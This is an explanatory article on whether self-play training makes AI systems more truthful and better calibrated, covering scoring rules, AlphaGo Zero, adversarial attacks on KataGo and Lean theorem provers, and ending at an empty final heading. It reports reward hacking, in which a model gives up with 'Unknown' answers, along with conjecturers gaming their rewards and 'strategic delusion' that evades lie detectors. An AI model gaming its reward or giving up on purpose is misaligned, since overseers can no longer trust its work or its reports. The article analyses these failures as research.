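# Self-play and truth: when more compute should make an AI system more accurate and better calibrated

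## What a self-play loop is, and what it would mean for one to track truth

Self-play trains an AI system by having copies of a model, or one model in several roles, act as each other's opponents or set each other problems. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, improved at board games by playing against itself. Language models get most of their early training from text that people wrote, and the supply of that text is limited. Self-play loosens this limit because developers with more computing power ("compute") can generate more games or problems to train on.

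More training does not necessarily make an AI system's answers more accurate, though. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Lukas Finnveden raised this issue in April 2026 in *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an article about what happens to tools for working out what is true once AI systems do much of the research and development behind them. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. They propose, among other things, designing a self-play loop for which there is good reason to believe that "scaling up compute will lead to genuinely truth-tracking performance". An answer tracks the truth if it would have been different had the facts been different.

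Self-play loops are worth designing early because there is some chance that models will become able to improve a lot from the right loop before they can think of it themselves. During that period, an existing design would be valuable. The article also suggests collecting human judgements about wise decisions, or recording researchers' internal discussions, and these are worth starting early because they take human time. Finnveden's earlier *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024) proposes a test for such projects: prefer problems that more compute will not solve by default. Loop design passes that test only if the obvious loops go wrong, because if any reasonable loop tracked the truth once it was big enough, there would be little to do in advance.

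Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden fear that a loop could produce powerful tools that steer people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing, because nobody has a reliable way to check. They call this epistemic misalignment. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to go bad once people optimise for it. They argue that coding agents are good partly because it is easy to check whether a program works. It is much harder to tell whether an attempt to clarify a concept succeeds or just feels satisfying, and a training process that rewards whatever human readers find helpful could easily become training in persuasion. Using AI systems as the judges leads to a regress, since something then has to ensure that subtle errors in the early systems shrink from round to round rather than compound.

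Comments on the LessWrong post *AI for AI for Epistemics* raise two objections. One commenter argued that better epistemics would also raise general capabilities, perhaps by as much, because much of good research is working out what is true, though the same commenter doubted that the trade-off is really one for one. This objection bears on whether anyone should build the loop, not on whether the loop would track truth. The other objection concerns how good a "good reason" has to be. The commenter who raised it held that only an understanding of what makes philosophical reasoning sound could justify high confidence that the problem is under control. A reply proposed the more modest aim of finding steps that help on the margin, with some luck still required.

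### One round of the loop

Take a loop that trains a language model to answer questions. A round goes like this.

1. A proposer, which may be the same model under different instructions, writes a question. Compute buys more questions here, and a search for ones at the right difficulty: a question that the model always or never gets right has little to teach it.
2. A solver answers. Compute buys more attempts at each question and longer reasoning within each attempt.
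3. An adjudicator decides which answers are right. It might be a proof checker, a program run, an event in the world, a human or another model. Compute buys more checks per answer and more careful ones.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that answers like the successful ones become more likely. Compute buys more adjustments, and room for a larger model.

Then a new round starts with the updated model in both roles. In a two-player game, proposing and answering happen in the same move, since each move sets the opponent a problem.

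Step 4 is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, each output gets a numerical reward, and the algorithm shifts the model towards outputs with higher rewards. Nobody has to show the model a correct answer. Most of the recent gains in mathematics and programming come from reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program compares the final answer with a known result and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Ordinary RLVR is not self-play, because people supply the questions and the known results. It becomes self-play when a copy of the model writes the questions and a program can still work out the correct answers.

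Compute helps least reliably at step 3. If an adjudicator's mistakes are random, running it ten times and taking the majority will remove most of them. If it consistently favors, say, answers written in a confident tone, all ten runs will repeat the mistake. Even a small weakness can do a lot of damage as the questions get harder. Suppose an adjudicator passes every right answer and one wrong answer in ten. When the solver gets 60 answers in 100 right, the adjudicator rewards 60 true answers and 4 false ones. If the proposer then raises the difficulty until the solver gets only 5 in 100 right, the same adjudicator rewards 5 true answers and 9 or 10 false ones, so about two thirds of what the loop reinforces is false.

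### Right, truthful, honest, calibrated

"Truth-tracking" is easy to confuse with several related properties, and a loop can improve one of them while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse. Suppose a patient has a stomach ulcer caused by the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. Her doctor asks a model whether the bacterium caused the ulcer, and the model answers yes.

The model gets full marks for task performance, but it may have been lucky. The bacterium is a common cause of ulcers, so a model that says yes to every such question will often be right, though it will be wrong about the next patient, whose ulcer came from painkillers. A model that checked this patient's test results and list of medicines would also say yes and get the same mark, but its answer would have changed if the facts had been different. A scorer given only one answer to one question can't tell the two models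 apart.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definitions of truthfulness and honesty. A system is truthful if everything it states is true, honest if it believes everything it states, and undeluded if everything it believes is true. These properties come in degrees, so in practice a truthful system is one that rarely states falsehoods. A system that is both honest and undeluded is also truthful, but a system can have any one of the three properties without the others. If a model's internal workings point to painkillers but it says "infection", the correct answer, because the doctor seems to favour it, its statement is true but dishonest. A model that blames painkillers because somebody entered the wrong medicines in the patient's record is honest but wrong.

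Evans and his colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as a standard for AI systems. Checking truthfulness requires looking only at the world, whereas checking honesty requires some account of what a language model believes, and it is unclear whether present systems have beliefs in the relevant sense. They also warn of "strategic delusion", in which training rewards both a false statement and honesty, and the model can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. That could happen in a self-play loop without anybody intending it. An adjudicator with a consistent weakness would reward the falsehood, and a lie detector added as a safeguard would find nothing, because the model would believe what it said.

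A model is calibrated if the claims it assigns a 70% probability are true 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities, so calibration is a property of many answers together. Evans and colleagues count it as part of a broader kind of truthfulness, along with clarity and openness about the limits of one's knowledge. Calibration alone is a weak property. If 60% of a clinic's ulcer patients have the infection, a model that gives every patient a 60% chance of having it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the doctor tell which patients are infected. It is also unclear what calibration means for claims whose outcome nobody ever learns, which Forethought lists as an open problem.

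Truth-seeking is the most ambitious of these notions. Qiu, in *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, defines it as a model's ability to "challenge its own parametric beliefs through reasoning", where parametric beliefs are those stored in the model's parameters during training. His example is a chatbot in 1543, trained on church texts and asked about Copernicus. It could conclude privately that Copernicus is right but deny it to please a clergyman, which is dishonest. It could say that Copernicus is wrong because the Pope says so, which is honest. Or it could reason that astronomical observation is a better guide than the Pope, and revise its view. The ulcer case is similar. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stress and stomach acid, so a model trained only on textbooks of that time could be honest, and score very well against an answer key of that time, while being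 wrong about the cause. Qiu admits that his definition leaves open when a model should challenge its beliefs, which it cannot do every time. His experiments also found very limited transfer between different aspects of truth-seeking, which suggests that the term may cover a cluster of abilities.

### Scoring a probability

Calibration is the easiest of these properties to turn into a reward, as long as someone eventually learns the outcome. The usual tool is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for weather forecasts and for which lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

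Say the model believes with probability 0.7 that the infection caused the ulcer, and reports a probability r. With probability 0.7 the infection is to blame and the loss is (1 − r)². With probability 0.3 it is not, and the loss is r². The expected loss is therefore

0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r² = (r − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The squared term is smallest at r = 0.7, where it is zero, so the model does best by reporting what it believes, with an expected loss of 0.21. Reporting certainty (r = 1) raises the expected loss to 0.30, and reporting 0.5 raises it to 0.25. For any belief p, the expected loss is (r − p)² + p(1 − p), so reporting p is always best. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Many reasonable-looking scores lack it. If the loss is the gap between the report and the outcome, without squaring, the expected loss is 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r, or 0.7 − 0.4r, which keeps falling until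 r reaches 1, so the model does best by exaggerating.

The leftover term, p(1 − p), is smallest when p is near 0 or 1, so the score rewards knowledge to some extent, as well as candour. The model that assigns 60% to every patient has an average loss of 0.24. Another model might sort the same patients into two equal groups and assign 90% to one and 30% to the other. If those probabilities are correct, it is just as well calibrated, but its average loss is 0.15.

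A right-or-wrong reward, as in RLVR, puts no pressure on the model's stated confidence. The model in the example can expect a reward of 0.7 whether it says 70%, says 99% or gives no figure. The reward also always favors guessing over admitting ignorance. Even an answer with a one-in-twenty chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests which count only accuracy reward unwarranted guessing in this way, and that this helps explain why language models keep producing confident falsehoods.

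In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tried the obvious fix, rewarding correctness and subtracting the Brier loss. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the paragraphs so that the model sometimes lacked the information it needed. With the right-or-wrong reward, the model answered 63.0% correctly, and the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.37. With the combined reward, it answered 62.1% correctly and the gap was 0.03. The gap was 0.53 before training, so the right-or-wrong reward did not worsen calibration on this task. On six other sets of questions, however, that reward raised the gap from 0.40 to 0.46, while the combined reward lowered it to 0.21, which is much better but still far from calibrated.

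### When the reward and the task come apart

One might consider dropping the reward for correctness and training on the Brier score alone. The table gives the reward for a few possible answers under each scheme.

| Answer and stated confidence | Right-or-wrong reward | Brier loss alone, as a penalty | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, 70% | 1 | −0.09 | 0.91 |
| Wrong, 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
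| Wrong, 70% | 0 | −0.49 | −0.49 |
| Wrong, 100% | 0 | −1 | −1 |

With the Brier loss alone, a wrong answer at 0% confidence scores as well as a right answer at 100%, and it is far easier to produce. The score is proper for reporting confidence in a given answer, but here the model also chooses the answer. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model. On easy mathematics problems, the model answered 95.4% correctly after training on the right-or-wrong reward and 0.03% after training on the Brier score. It also gave replies such as "Unknown" at confidence 0 instead of attempting an answer.

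This is reward hacking, in which training raises the reward by exploiting errors in the adjudicator without improving the work. The adjudicator here includes the formula that turns a verdict into a number. Reward hacking requires no cunning, because the algorithm strengthens whatever earned more, and giving up earned more. The resulting model also does very well by most of the definitions above, since it states almost no falsehoods and its confidence matches its accuracy. Evans and colleagues noted that a system that makes no statements is trivially truthful and honest, so any measure of truthfulness has to come with a measure of how much the system says.

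Adding the reward for correctness removes the incentive to give up. A calibrated answer with probability p of being right then scores p − p(1 − p) on average, which is p². That is never below zero and rises with p, so an honest attempt beats a deliberate error and a better attempt beats a worse one. Tan and colleagues also tried counting the Brier loss twice, which changes the average to p(2p − 1). This is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model then scores higher by giving up on any question it would probably get wrong. On the hardest of the questions with missing paragraphs, accuracy fell from 21.0% to 9.6%. On the easiest it fell from 62.7% to 53.0%. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on one set of mathematics problems but hardly moved on another, even on hard problems that the model got right only a third of the time. So the algebra shows which shortcuts would raise the reward,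 but not whether a given training run will find them.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the combined reward's safety to the Brier loss being bounded, unlike the logarithmic score, another proper rule, whose penalty for a confident error has no limit. But the doubled version is also bounded and is not safe, so the penalty must also be small enough relative to the reward for being right.

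All these formulas also treat the adjudicator's verdict as the outcome, and no choice of weights removes that limit. Suppose the model's answers about ulcers are right 70% of the time, and the adjudicator passes every right answer and a fifth of the wrong ones. The adjudicator then passes 76% of the answers, so the Brier loss is smallest when the model reports 76% confidence. The model has accurately learned how often the adjudicator will agree with it, but it overstates how often it is right. Tan and colleagues list the same weakness among the limits of their own experiments, where grading errors may affect the confidence that the model learns to state.

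## Board games: self-play decided by the rules

The rules of a board game decide the winner without error. When a game of Go ends, a short program can work out who won, and misleading play cannot make it miscount. If more compute makes self-play systems more accurate in any setting, it should do so in board games.

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules.

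### How AlphaGo Zero learns

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a program with a single neural network. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move, which serves as a first guess at what to play. It also outputs a value, which predicts the result for the player to move on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). The parameters are random at first, so both outputs start as noise. Training then repeats these steps:

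1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. A simulation follows a line of play from the current position, preferring moves with a high average value so far, plus a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program averages that value into the score of every move on the line.
2. The program picks a move, favouring those that many simulations went through. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
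3. The training algorithm goes back over positions from recent games. It shifts the network's move probabilities towards the share of simulations that each move received, and the value towards the actual result.
4. The new network plays 400 test games against the best one so far, and takes over the self-play if it wins more than 55% of them.

For each position, step 3 minimises

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ,

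where z is the result (+1 or −1), v is the network's value, πₐ is the search's share for move a, and pₐ is the network's probability for that move. A further small term discourages large parameters.

The loop improves because the search plays much better than the network alone. The network might favour a move that loses a group of stones three moves later. The search plays those three moves out, so the network only has to recognise a loss that is already on the board. Averaging over many positions also cancels some of the network's errors, and when a simulation reaches the end of a game, the rules supply the exact result. In the final version of AlphaGo Zero, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with search. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75% of games. The network therefore learns by imitating play much stronger than its own, and the improved network then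 makes the search better.

The first run took three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games. It beat AlphaGo Master, a stronger program whose training had begun with human games, by 89 games to 11.

The method depended little on Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that used almost the same loop to learn chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with a separate network for each. AlphaZero skips the test in step 4 and always plays with the latest network. Its chess training took nine hours and 44 million games, which were generated on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. After four hours it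 had overtaken Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion. In a 100-game match against Stockfish it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It also beat Elmo, the computer shogi champion, by 90 games to 8 with two draws, and the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 to 40.

### Why two-player zero-sum games suit the method

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A debate between two copies of a model can have the same form. A zero-sum game's minimax value is the best average result a player can guarantee against any opponent. A minimax strategy guarantees this value, so in a balanced game a player who uses one does not lose on average. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) notes that sound self-play algorithms converge to minimax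 strategies, and that with enough compute and memory they could in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game. A program can therefore prepare for opponents it has never played by practising against itself.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this ideal. It is how much more than the minimax value a best-responding opponent can win. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the minimax value is 0. If a player chooses rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each, the best response is always to play paper. This wins 0.4 points a game on average, so the player's strategy has an exploitability of 0.4. Playing each option a third of the time reduces it to 0.

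The same game also shows how naive self-play can cycle. Suppose each new version of a program learns the best response to the version before it. If one version always plays rock, the next always plays paper, the one after that always plays scissors, and the next returns to rock. Every version beats its predecessor in every game, so all of them would pass a test like the one in step 4, yet each is as exploitable as the last. A program can avoid this cycle by responding to the average of all earlier versions, because that average drifts towards playing each move a third of the time. The proofs of convergence cover idealised procedures like this one, but not a neural network that trains on its own recent games, as AlphaGo Zero does.

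Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly throughout training, without the oscillations that earlier research had led people to expect.

### Playing strength grows predictably with compute

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how playing strength grows with training compute in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and compared them with MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. A fit to the smaller boards predicted the results on the larger ones well.

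Jones found that a player with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two thirds of the games. The same thing would happen, Jones points out, if each player drew as many random numbers as it had units of compute, and the highest number won. This may mean that training collects a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to compute, though Jones says the match could be a coincidence. Compute during play can also replace compute during training. A player trained with ten times more compute needed only about one fifteenth as much search to play equally well.

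Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a similar pattern in Connect Four and in Pentago, where players try to line up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters. Suppose two agents train with compute C₁ and C₂, and each has the best network size for its budget. The expected score of agent 1, counting a draw as half a win, is then

E₁ = 1 / (1 + (C₂/C₁)^α),

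with α about 0.55 in both games. An agent with twice the compute would therefore score 59%, and one with ten times the compute 78%. The same formula holds for the number of network parameters when agents train for as long as it helps, with an exponent of 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. Dividing one exponent by the other shows that the best network size grows roughly as compute to the power 0.62. As *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes, a developer can use such laws to choose the model size before training starts.

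The exponents differ between games. Jones's results for Hex correspond to an exponent of about 1.3, and Neumann and Gros could not explain why it is so much higher. In Oware, a game of moving seeds between pits, they found a compute exponent of only 0.37, and their largest networks played worse than smaller ones, probably because of a training problem. In Connect Four, the gains stop once agents come within 10 Elo points of a perfect solver, because the agents have almost nothing left to learn about winning.

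### Whether the network's judgements get truer

Elo ratings record who wins. They don't show whether the program is right about the positions it plays. The nearest thing to a belief in these systems is the value, and in Go it is easy to read as a probability. Rescale v to a predicted chance of winning, q = (1 + v)/2, and write o for the result, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Then

(z − v)² = 4(o − q)²,

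which is four times the Brier score. So AlphaGo Zero trains its value on a proper scoring rule, against outcomes that nobody can fake. It has no incentive to give up for the sake of an easy prediction, as the language model that answered "Unknown" did, because training shifts its moves towards the search's choices and the search looks for wins.

AlphaGo Zero's value estimates the chance of winning if both sides continue to play as the program does. Silver and colleagues also trained a network on human games. It predicted the results of professional games better than the self-play network did, even though the self-play program could beat it within a day of starting to train. AlphaGo Zero may still have judged those positions correctly for its own games. Professionals make different mistakes from the program's, so a position that is clearly won between two copies of AlphaGo Zero may be about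 even between two people. Good predictions about self-play games are therefore not necessarily good predictions about games between other players.

Neumann and Gros produced Connect Four positions by making random moves, used a perfect solver to label each as won, drawn or lost, and compared the labels with the values from fully trained agents. The error in the values barely changed with network size, falling a little and then rising again, even though the largest agents played almost perfectly. Search can make up for some bad evaluations, but I think the more important explanation is that the positions came from random moves.

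 Two strong players would seldom reach a board that random moves produced, so self-play gives the network little practice at judging one.

### KataGo's blind spot

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for positions that a strong program misjudges. They targeted KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by AlphaZero-style self-play. It had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one high-end graphics processor.

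The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to play only against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network but had no access to its parameters. An untrained adversary would lose every game against KataGo at full strength, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions and moved it on to stronger ones as it began to win.

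The first adversary won on a technicality. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on. It won 99.9% of games this way, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and trained a new adversary.

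The new adversary drew KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. Its training used about 14% as much compute as KataGo's. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and 97.3% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. When KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

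Human amateurs easily beat this adversary, which beats KataGo, which beats professionals. This is the circle from rock-paper-scissors at a superhuman level of play. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that such circles become rarer in games like Go as players get better.

KataGo's predictions were badly wrong in these games. For most of a typical losing game, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. A prediction of 99% has a Brier loss of 0.98 if the game is lost, compared with 0.25 for a prediction of 50%. KataGo won fewer than 3% of the games at 4,096 simulations, so its confidence against this opponent was about as miscalibrated as possible. Its predictions were far better in games against copies of itself.

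People could use the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned the strategy from the adversary's game records and played it without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat virtually anyone. Other players used the same idea to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and other strong programs. The strategy therefore exploits an error about rings that several programs share, and is unlikely to be just a lucky sequence of moves that the adversary memorised.

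Wang and colleagues acknowledge that KataGo was bound to have some weakness, because perfect play in Go is infeasible. The important question is how easily an opponent can find one. Go players had played against KataGo and used it for analysis since 2019 and, as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began setting up 0.08% of its self-play games with the ring attack already under way. By May 2023, they had a network that won all 50 games against the original adversary while running just 32 simulations per move. After further training, however, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move.

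Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks with this defence and two other defences. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. Convolutional networks analyse the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why KataGo misjudged large rings. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defence.

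| Defence | Attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
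| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The network's input shows which moves are forbidden, so missing information did not cause the mistake.

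The defences gave some protection. The network from the nine-round contest beat every earlier adversary in the series, and the separately trained attacker rarely beat it when the network searched more deeply. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But in the nine-round contest, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them, and a new attacker trained with less than 5% as much compute as the finished network could still beat it at 512 simulations.

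Because the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. Self-play could leave such a gap because the opponent is a copy with the same blind spot. If neither side recognises that a ring is in danger, neither attacks it, and no result ever contradicts the network's confidence. If a certain kind of position comes up in one self-play game in a million, a Brier loss of 0.98 in that game adds only about 0.000001 to the average. There is then almost no training pressure to correct the error, and playing more games of the same kind doesn't change the proportion. The network can therefore be accurate and well calibrated on the positions that self-play visits but very wrong on others.

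But the defended networks trained on many rings and still failed on new ones that differed in ways a human player would barely notice, so missing positions can't be the whole explanation. The networks had learned to handle particular rings but not the general principle, which people can explain to a novice. Both groups of researchers suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using algorithms that aim more directly at minimax play, but neither group tested these methods on Go.

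### When there are more than two players

Even the theoretical guarantee fails when players can gain by cooperating. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and need allies to make progress. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so they must signal their intentions through their moves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin et al., 2021) describes DORA, a program trained on this version by self-play, with no human games.

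DORA became superhuman in a two-player variant of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game, its success depended on which agents it played against. A single agent that had learned from human games lost by a wide margin to six DORA agents, but a single DORA agent did no better than average against six agents that had learned from human games.

A good move in Diplomacy depends on how the other players will respond, much as the safe side of the road depends on where everyone else drives. DORA's copies settled on conventions that worked among themselves but differed radically from human ones, even though the rules scored every game correctly and nobody had found a bug in DORA's play. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that many other sets of conventions would be just as stable.

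*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* argues that in games with cooperation, self-play alone cannot guarantee good results with human partners, even with infinite compute and memory. Self-play has still worked well in some games with many players, such as six-player poker, where the players' interests are almost entirely opposed. By contrast, if agents learned from scratch to cooperate by sending each other free-form messages, they would almost certainly not end up using English.

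## Theorem proving: self-play decided by a proof checker

A proof checker settles a mathematical question about as firmly as the rules of Go settle a game, and mathematics never runs out of problems. The checker is a program that reads a statement and its proof, both written in a formal language, and tests whether each step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems by fixed rules of logic. If one step fails, it rejects the whole proof. Most AI systems that prove theorems use a checker called Lean.

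An accepted proof therefore tracks the truth, because Lean would not have accepted a proof of a false statement unless Lean itself had a bug. This matters most on hard problems, where even a few wrongly accepted answers can outnumber the right ones. Lean accepts almost no wrong proofs, so a prover that succeeds once in a thousand attempts can safely learn from that one success. A failed attempt is much less informative, since the statement may be false or just too hard for the prover. The training doesn't improve calibration, because a prover outputs proofs and no probabilities.

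### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean can check that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, the claim that a − b + b = a is true in ordinary arithmetic but false in Lean if a and b are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero. There 2 − 3 is 0, so 2 − 3 + 3 is 3. A careless translation can thus turn a true statement into one that nobody can prove. It can also make a statement trivially true. If the premises are that x is greater than 1 and less than 0, any conclusion about x follows because no such x exists, and Lean will accept the proof.

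Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran into this problem when they assembled a set of hard problems. They started from a large collection of ordinary mathematics problems that software had translated into Lean. They removed the easy ones, along with every statement whose negation a prover could prove, and drew 5,000 of the rest at random. GPT-5 mini judged 1,677 of these, about a third, to be unprovable, which left 3,323. That share is only a model's judgment, and it is probably well above the error rate in the original collection, because removing easy problems leaves a larger share of impossible ones. The researchers also told GPT-5 mini to count statements with contradictory premises as provable, so statements that a bad translation had made vacuous could stay in unless a prover had already found them easy.

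During training, a mistranslation mostly wastes compute, because any proof Lean accepts is still a correct proof of the translated statement, and the prover can learn from it. A mistranslation does more harm when someone later takes the theorem as the answer to the original question. To prevent that, a person who understands both the question and Lean's definitions has to check that the formal statement matches the question, which is usually far less work than reading the proof.

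A Lean check also doesn't show whether a statement is worth proving. This hardly matters to someone who already has a problem to solve, but a self-play loop has to find its own problems, and there are endless true statements from which a prover would learn nothing useful.

### STP and AlphaProof

The simplest way to train a prover with Lean is expert iteration. The model attempts many theorems, Lean checks the proofs, the developers train the model on the correct ones, and the cycle repeats. Dong and Ma (2025) observe in *STP* that progress soon stalls. Once the model can prove the easier theorems, nearly all its attempts at the others fail, so there are few new correct proofs to train on.

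Their Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) gets around this by writing its own exercises. A language model plays two roles, conjecturer (the proposer in this loop) and prover. The conjecturer receives a theorem, its proof and a lemma from that proof, and writes a related statement. The prover attempts these conjectures and the original theorems, and trains on the proofs that Lean accepts. The conjecturer trains to write statements that the prover can barely prove, so the exercises get harder as the prover improves.

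However, a conjecture can be just barely provable without being interesting. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tend to cluster in a few topics even when the starting theorems are varied, and that its training can be unstable because the training problems keep changing. Dong and Ma used hand-written rules to filter out inelegant conjectures. Minimo, an earlier system that tried to build up mathematics from axioms alone, had a similar problem. Its conjectures got longer and more complicated instead of deeper.

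AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, relied more on problems that people had written. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it learned to find Lean proofs by reinforcement learning. It trained on 80 million statements that software had translated into Lean, according to Nature Asia (2025). In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. Their score was equivalent to a silver medal, though the programs needed several days of computation. People translated the competition problems into Lean by hand.

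AlphaProof comes closest to self-play on problems it cannot solve directly. A Gemini model writes variants of the problem, and AlphaProof trains on them before returning to the original. The Gemini model does not learn from the results, so it cannot adjust the variants' difficulty as AlphaProof improves. Bailey and colleagues later tested whether this limitation matters.

### Self-Guided Self-Play

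Bailey and colleagues argue that self-play for language models tends to stall in long runs because the Conjecturer learns to hack its reward. To discourage this, their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), adds a third role, the Guide, to the Solver and the Conjecturer. All three start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained extensively in Lean. The aim is to solve as many of the 3,323 problems as possible.

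1. For each problem that the Solver has not yet solved, the Conjecturer writes one related statement that should be simpler to prove.
2. The Solver makes eight attempts at every problem and every conjecture, and Lean checks them.
3. The Solver trains on the correct proofs, but only for statements that it proved in at most half of its attempts. This keeps the training on hard material.
4. The Guide scores each conjecture, and the Conjecturer trains on a reward that combines this score with the difficulty of the conjecture.

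The Conjecturer's reward is

R = R_solve × R_guide.

If s is the share of attempts at a conjecture that succeed, R_solve is 1 − s. It drops to zero if no attempt succeeds, or if s is among the highest 30% in that round. The Guide rates the conjecture's relevance to the unsolved problem from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and sets redundancy to 1 if some premises are unnecessary. Then

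R_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

with zero as the minimum. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero.

If the Solver proves a conjecture in two of its eight attempts, R_solve is 0.75. If the Guide gives the conjecture a relevance of 4 and a complexity of 1, with no redundant premises, R_guide is 6 and the reward is 4.5. An equally difficult and relevant conjecture with a complexity of 3 gets a reward of 0. Before training, the algorithm rescales each round's rewards to run from 0 to 1.

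The Guide is a model whose judgments are only opinions, so it is much easier to fool than Lean. But it only influences what the Solver practises on. Lean still checks the proofs, so the Guide's mistakes can waste compute but cannot get a false proof accepted. The Guide's standards came partly from the researchers, who read conjectures from a long trial run, noted what was wrong with them, and changed the instructions so that the Guide would mark such conjectures down. They gave the Guide some initial training to make its output readable by their software, then kept it fixed during self-play. They expect that a fixed Guide will not be enough for the hardest problems.

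### What 6.3 million generations bought

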